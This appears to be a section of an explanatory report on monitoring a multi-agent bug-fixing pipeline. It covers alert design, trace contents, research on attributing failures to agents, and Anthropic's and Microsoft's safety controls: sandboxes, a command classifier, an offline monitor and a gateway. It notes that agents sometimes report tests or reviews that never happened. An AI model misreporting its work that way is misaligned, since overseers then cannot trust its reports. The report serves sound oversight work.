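The bug-fixing company's low volume is a bigger problem. Fewer than two reports arrive in an average hour, and a single failure uses 2% of the monthly budget of 50 failures. If only one report arrives in an hour and the pipeline fails on it, that hour's failure rate is 100% and the alert fires. A pipeline that failed on 5% of reports at random, and so just met its objective, would send about 13 urgent alerts a month and cross the three-day threshold more than half the time.

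Google's suggestions for services with little traffic include generating artificial requests, combining related services, lowering the objective and using a longer period. The bug-fixing company could also count reports instead of hours. For example, it could divide the reports into blocks of 20, each of which takes about 14 hours to fill, and alert an engineer at the fifth failure in any block. A pipeline with a 5% failure rate would trigger this alert about once every eight months. At a 30% failure rate, each block would have a 76% chance of triggering it. A complete breakdown would trigger it after five to nine reports, or roughly four to six hours.

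The company could set another alert for when no report has finished within a set period, such as six hours. If the pipeline normally finishes 1.4 reports an hour, a given six-hour period would pass without a finished report by chance only about once in 4,000 times. The period has to be longer at night and at weekends, when fewer reports arrive.

The company can use known bugs as artificial requests. Sending one through a test copy of the pipeline every two hours would reveal an outage even when few real requests arrive, though it adds 360 runs a month to the 1,000 real ones. The company should leave these runs out of its success rate because, as Google warns, successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect real users.

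All of these alerts need a quick result, such as the check on the day of release. They matter less for a company this small, because 50 failures a month is fewer than two a day and an engineer can look into each one. Google says that investigating every failure can make sense when single requests are valuable. Irreversible harm needs an immediate alert whatever the burn rate.

### What a trace has to record

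An alert shows that something is wrong but not where, so engineers need the task's trace to find the fault. For the wrong tax on the invoice, the trace would show that the handoff to the deployer didn't mention the switch.

| What to record | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| One task number on every step, and which step started which | Which agents worked on this report, and in what order? |
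| The version of each agent's model, instructions and tools | Did the failures begin when the coder's model changed? |
| The exact text that each agent received and produced | Did the handoff mention the switch? |
| Every tool call, with its result and any retries | Did the tester run the tests or only claim to have run them? |
| When each step joined a queue, started and finished | Was the review slow, or did the change wait for it? |
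| Tokens and money used | Which failures cost the most? |
| The result of every check and, later, the 14-day outcome | Which approved changes turned out not to work? |

A program outside the agents should write the trace, since agents sometimes report tests or reviews that never took place.

User-uptime needs much less than this. Hauer and colleagues required only a user identifier, a time and a result for each operation, though they also found it useful to record the operation type and the user's organisation. Even so, Google took about a year to introduce the measure across its office applications. Most of that time went into deciding which operations to count and whether users could notice when they failed. A company that records everything its agents do will still have to make those decisions.

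Traces also contain sensitive data, such as the customer's invoices in the tax case. Deleting traces early reduces the risk of a leak, but the company doesn't know which fixes have failed until at least 14 days after their release. It could keep every trace for a month or two, then delete all but the failures and a random sample of successes for comparison.

### Finding the agent and the step

Reading traces by hand takes a long time. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, or about 27 minutes per record. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

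The experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then had language models look for the same error in three ways: reading the whole record at once, going through it one step at a time until they found a mistake, or repeatedly picking the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages GPT-4o's results over two groups of systems, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

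| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right about half the time, but the best method for finding the decisive step was barely better than a random guess. On one group of systems, it did worse than guessing (15.3% against 19.1%) when it wasn't given the correct answer, which a company seldom has for live tasks. Accuracy also fell as the records grew longer, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in records of more than about 90 steps. The bug-fixing pipeline would produce records that long if each of its five agents made 20 model calls.

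A guess that lands close to the decisive error can still help an engineer. In the group with longer records, the model that read the whole record at once guessed within five steps of the error 43% of the time.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones probably do better. Researchers have begun to train models specifically for this task. *StepFinder* (2026) trains a model on failures that a language model has rewritten to contain a different error, and tests it on the same 184 records. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that a fairly small trained model has beaten larger general ones on these records.

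*Structural Baselines Matter* also gives a reason to distrust such scores. They depend on where the labelled errors fall in the record. If a quarter of the errors were at the second step, a program that always answered "step two" would be right 25% of the time without reading the record. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone.

Looking for a single responsible step may also be the wrong approach. The tax fix would have worked if the coder had left the switch on or if the deployer had turned it on. Under the earliest-error rule, the coder is at fault, although the best repair may be a required field in the handoff. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark, scores each method against a single responsible agent and a single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark for ambiguous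 cases like the tax fix, with expert labels that allow more than one view of the cause.

Totals of how often each agent is blamed across many failures are more dependable than the verdict on any single failure. In Magentic-One, the hand-built system in the 2025 study, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these totals are a better basis for improving a system.

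Totals can still mislead a company that counts failures against each agent's share of the error budget. Suppose the coder causes 30 of a month's 50 failures and the other four agents cause five each. A model that identifies the right agent 53.5% of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly, would attribute about 18 failures to the coder and eight to each of the others. The coder would still have the most failures, but every other agent would appear to have exceeded its limit of five.

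Engineers can test a suspected cause by replaying the task. They could mention the switch in the coder's handoff and see whether the deployer then releases a working fix. They should also rerun the original handoff a few times, because a task that failed by chance may succeed when rerun without any change.

### Monitoring at Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem under several safety controls. Martin and colleagues put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action offline. The grader checked the proofs themselves. A business needs to monitor both safety and correctness, because an agent can reach a correct result by harmful means.

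Every request from a sandbox to the model, the shared files or the database passed through one gateway. Such a gateway is a good place to record traces because agents cannot bypass it. Martin and colleagues also had to monitor computing resources. When the agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

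Checking actions in advance makes sense where one bad action can do lasting harm, but even rare false alarms add up over the many actions agents take on one report. The bug-fixing company could limit advance checks to the deployer, whose actions affect customers directly, and review the other agents' actions afterwards.

Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, a two-part guide from October 2026, draws on several systems that customers run on Microsoft's platform. Most agents on the platform produce traces by default in OpenTelemetry, an open standard. Customers remain responsible for the business outcome and for evidence that the whole system behaves correctly.

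Microsoft recommends that a team release exactly the version it tested. Its platform sends users to the newest version by default, so the team has to pin the current version before creating a new one. Otherwise, customers' reports could go to an untested version of the coder, and engineers might look elsewhere first for the cause of a falling success rate. The guide also treats each region as a separate release that needs its own evidence, because a system's settings or tools may differ between regions.

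Microsoft's recommended measures include progress and cost per useful outcome. Progress matters because an agent that makes many tool calls can produce output for a long time before any of it is useful. To illustrate cost per useful outcome, suppose the bug-fixing pipeline costs $4.00 per report and fixes 900 of 1,000, so each working fix costs $4.44. A cheaper coder reduces the cost to $3.60 per report, but the pipeline then fixes only 800. Each working fix now costs $4.50, not counting the cost of handling the 100 extra failures.

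Microsoft also advises companies to protect their traces, which contain copies of prompts, internal documents and tool results. Several of the monitoring features it describes were still in preview in October, and Microsoft advises against using preview features in production. Microsoft sells the platform, and its advice comes from work with customers, not from a controlled comparison.

### Who acts on each measure

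A measure is worth collecting only if someone will act when it changes. In a plan for the bug-fixing pipeline, measures of what customers receive take priority, and measures of individual agents help engineers find the cause of a failure.

| Measure | Purpose | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports with a fix that still works after 14 days | Shows whether the company meets its 95% objective | Product manager, who decides with the engineers whether to put reliability first |
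| The same share for each customer and kind of bug | Reveals groups of failures that the overall rate hides | Product manager |
| Share of reports finished by their deadline | Reveals delays between agents as well as within them | Engineer responsible for the orchestrator |
| Human check of all flagged tasks and 200 others a month | Corrects the failure rate and measures the grader's mistakes | Support staff check the tasks, and the grader's engineer adjusts it |
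| Five failures in a block of 20 reports, or six hours without a finished report | Detects a sudden breakdown | Engineer on call |
| Known bugs sent through a test copy every two hours | Detects an outage when few reports arrive | Engineer on call |
| Attempts to take an action that nobody can undo | Prevents lasting harm | A person with authority to approve or refuse the action |
| Plans that the coder returns to the planner | Gives early warning of poor handoffs | Planner's engineer |
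| Share of model and tool calls that succeed at the first attempt | Gives early warning of overload that retries hide | Engineer responsible for the shared service |
| Failures attributed to each agent over three months | Shows where to look first, without automatic penalties | Engineers of the agents concerned |
| Cost per working fix | Shows whether a cheaper or better agent is worth using | Product manager |
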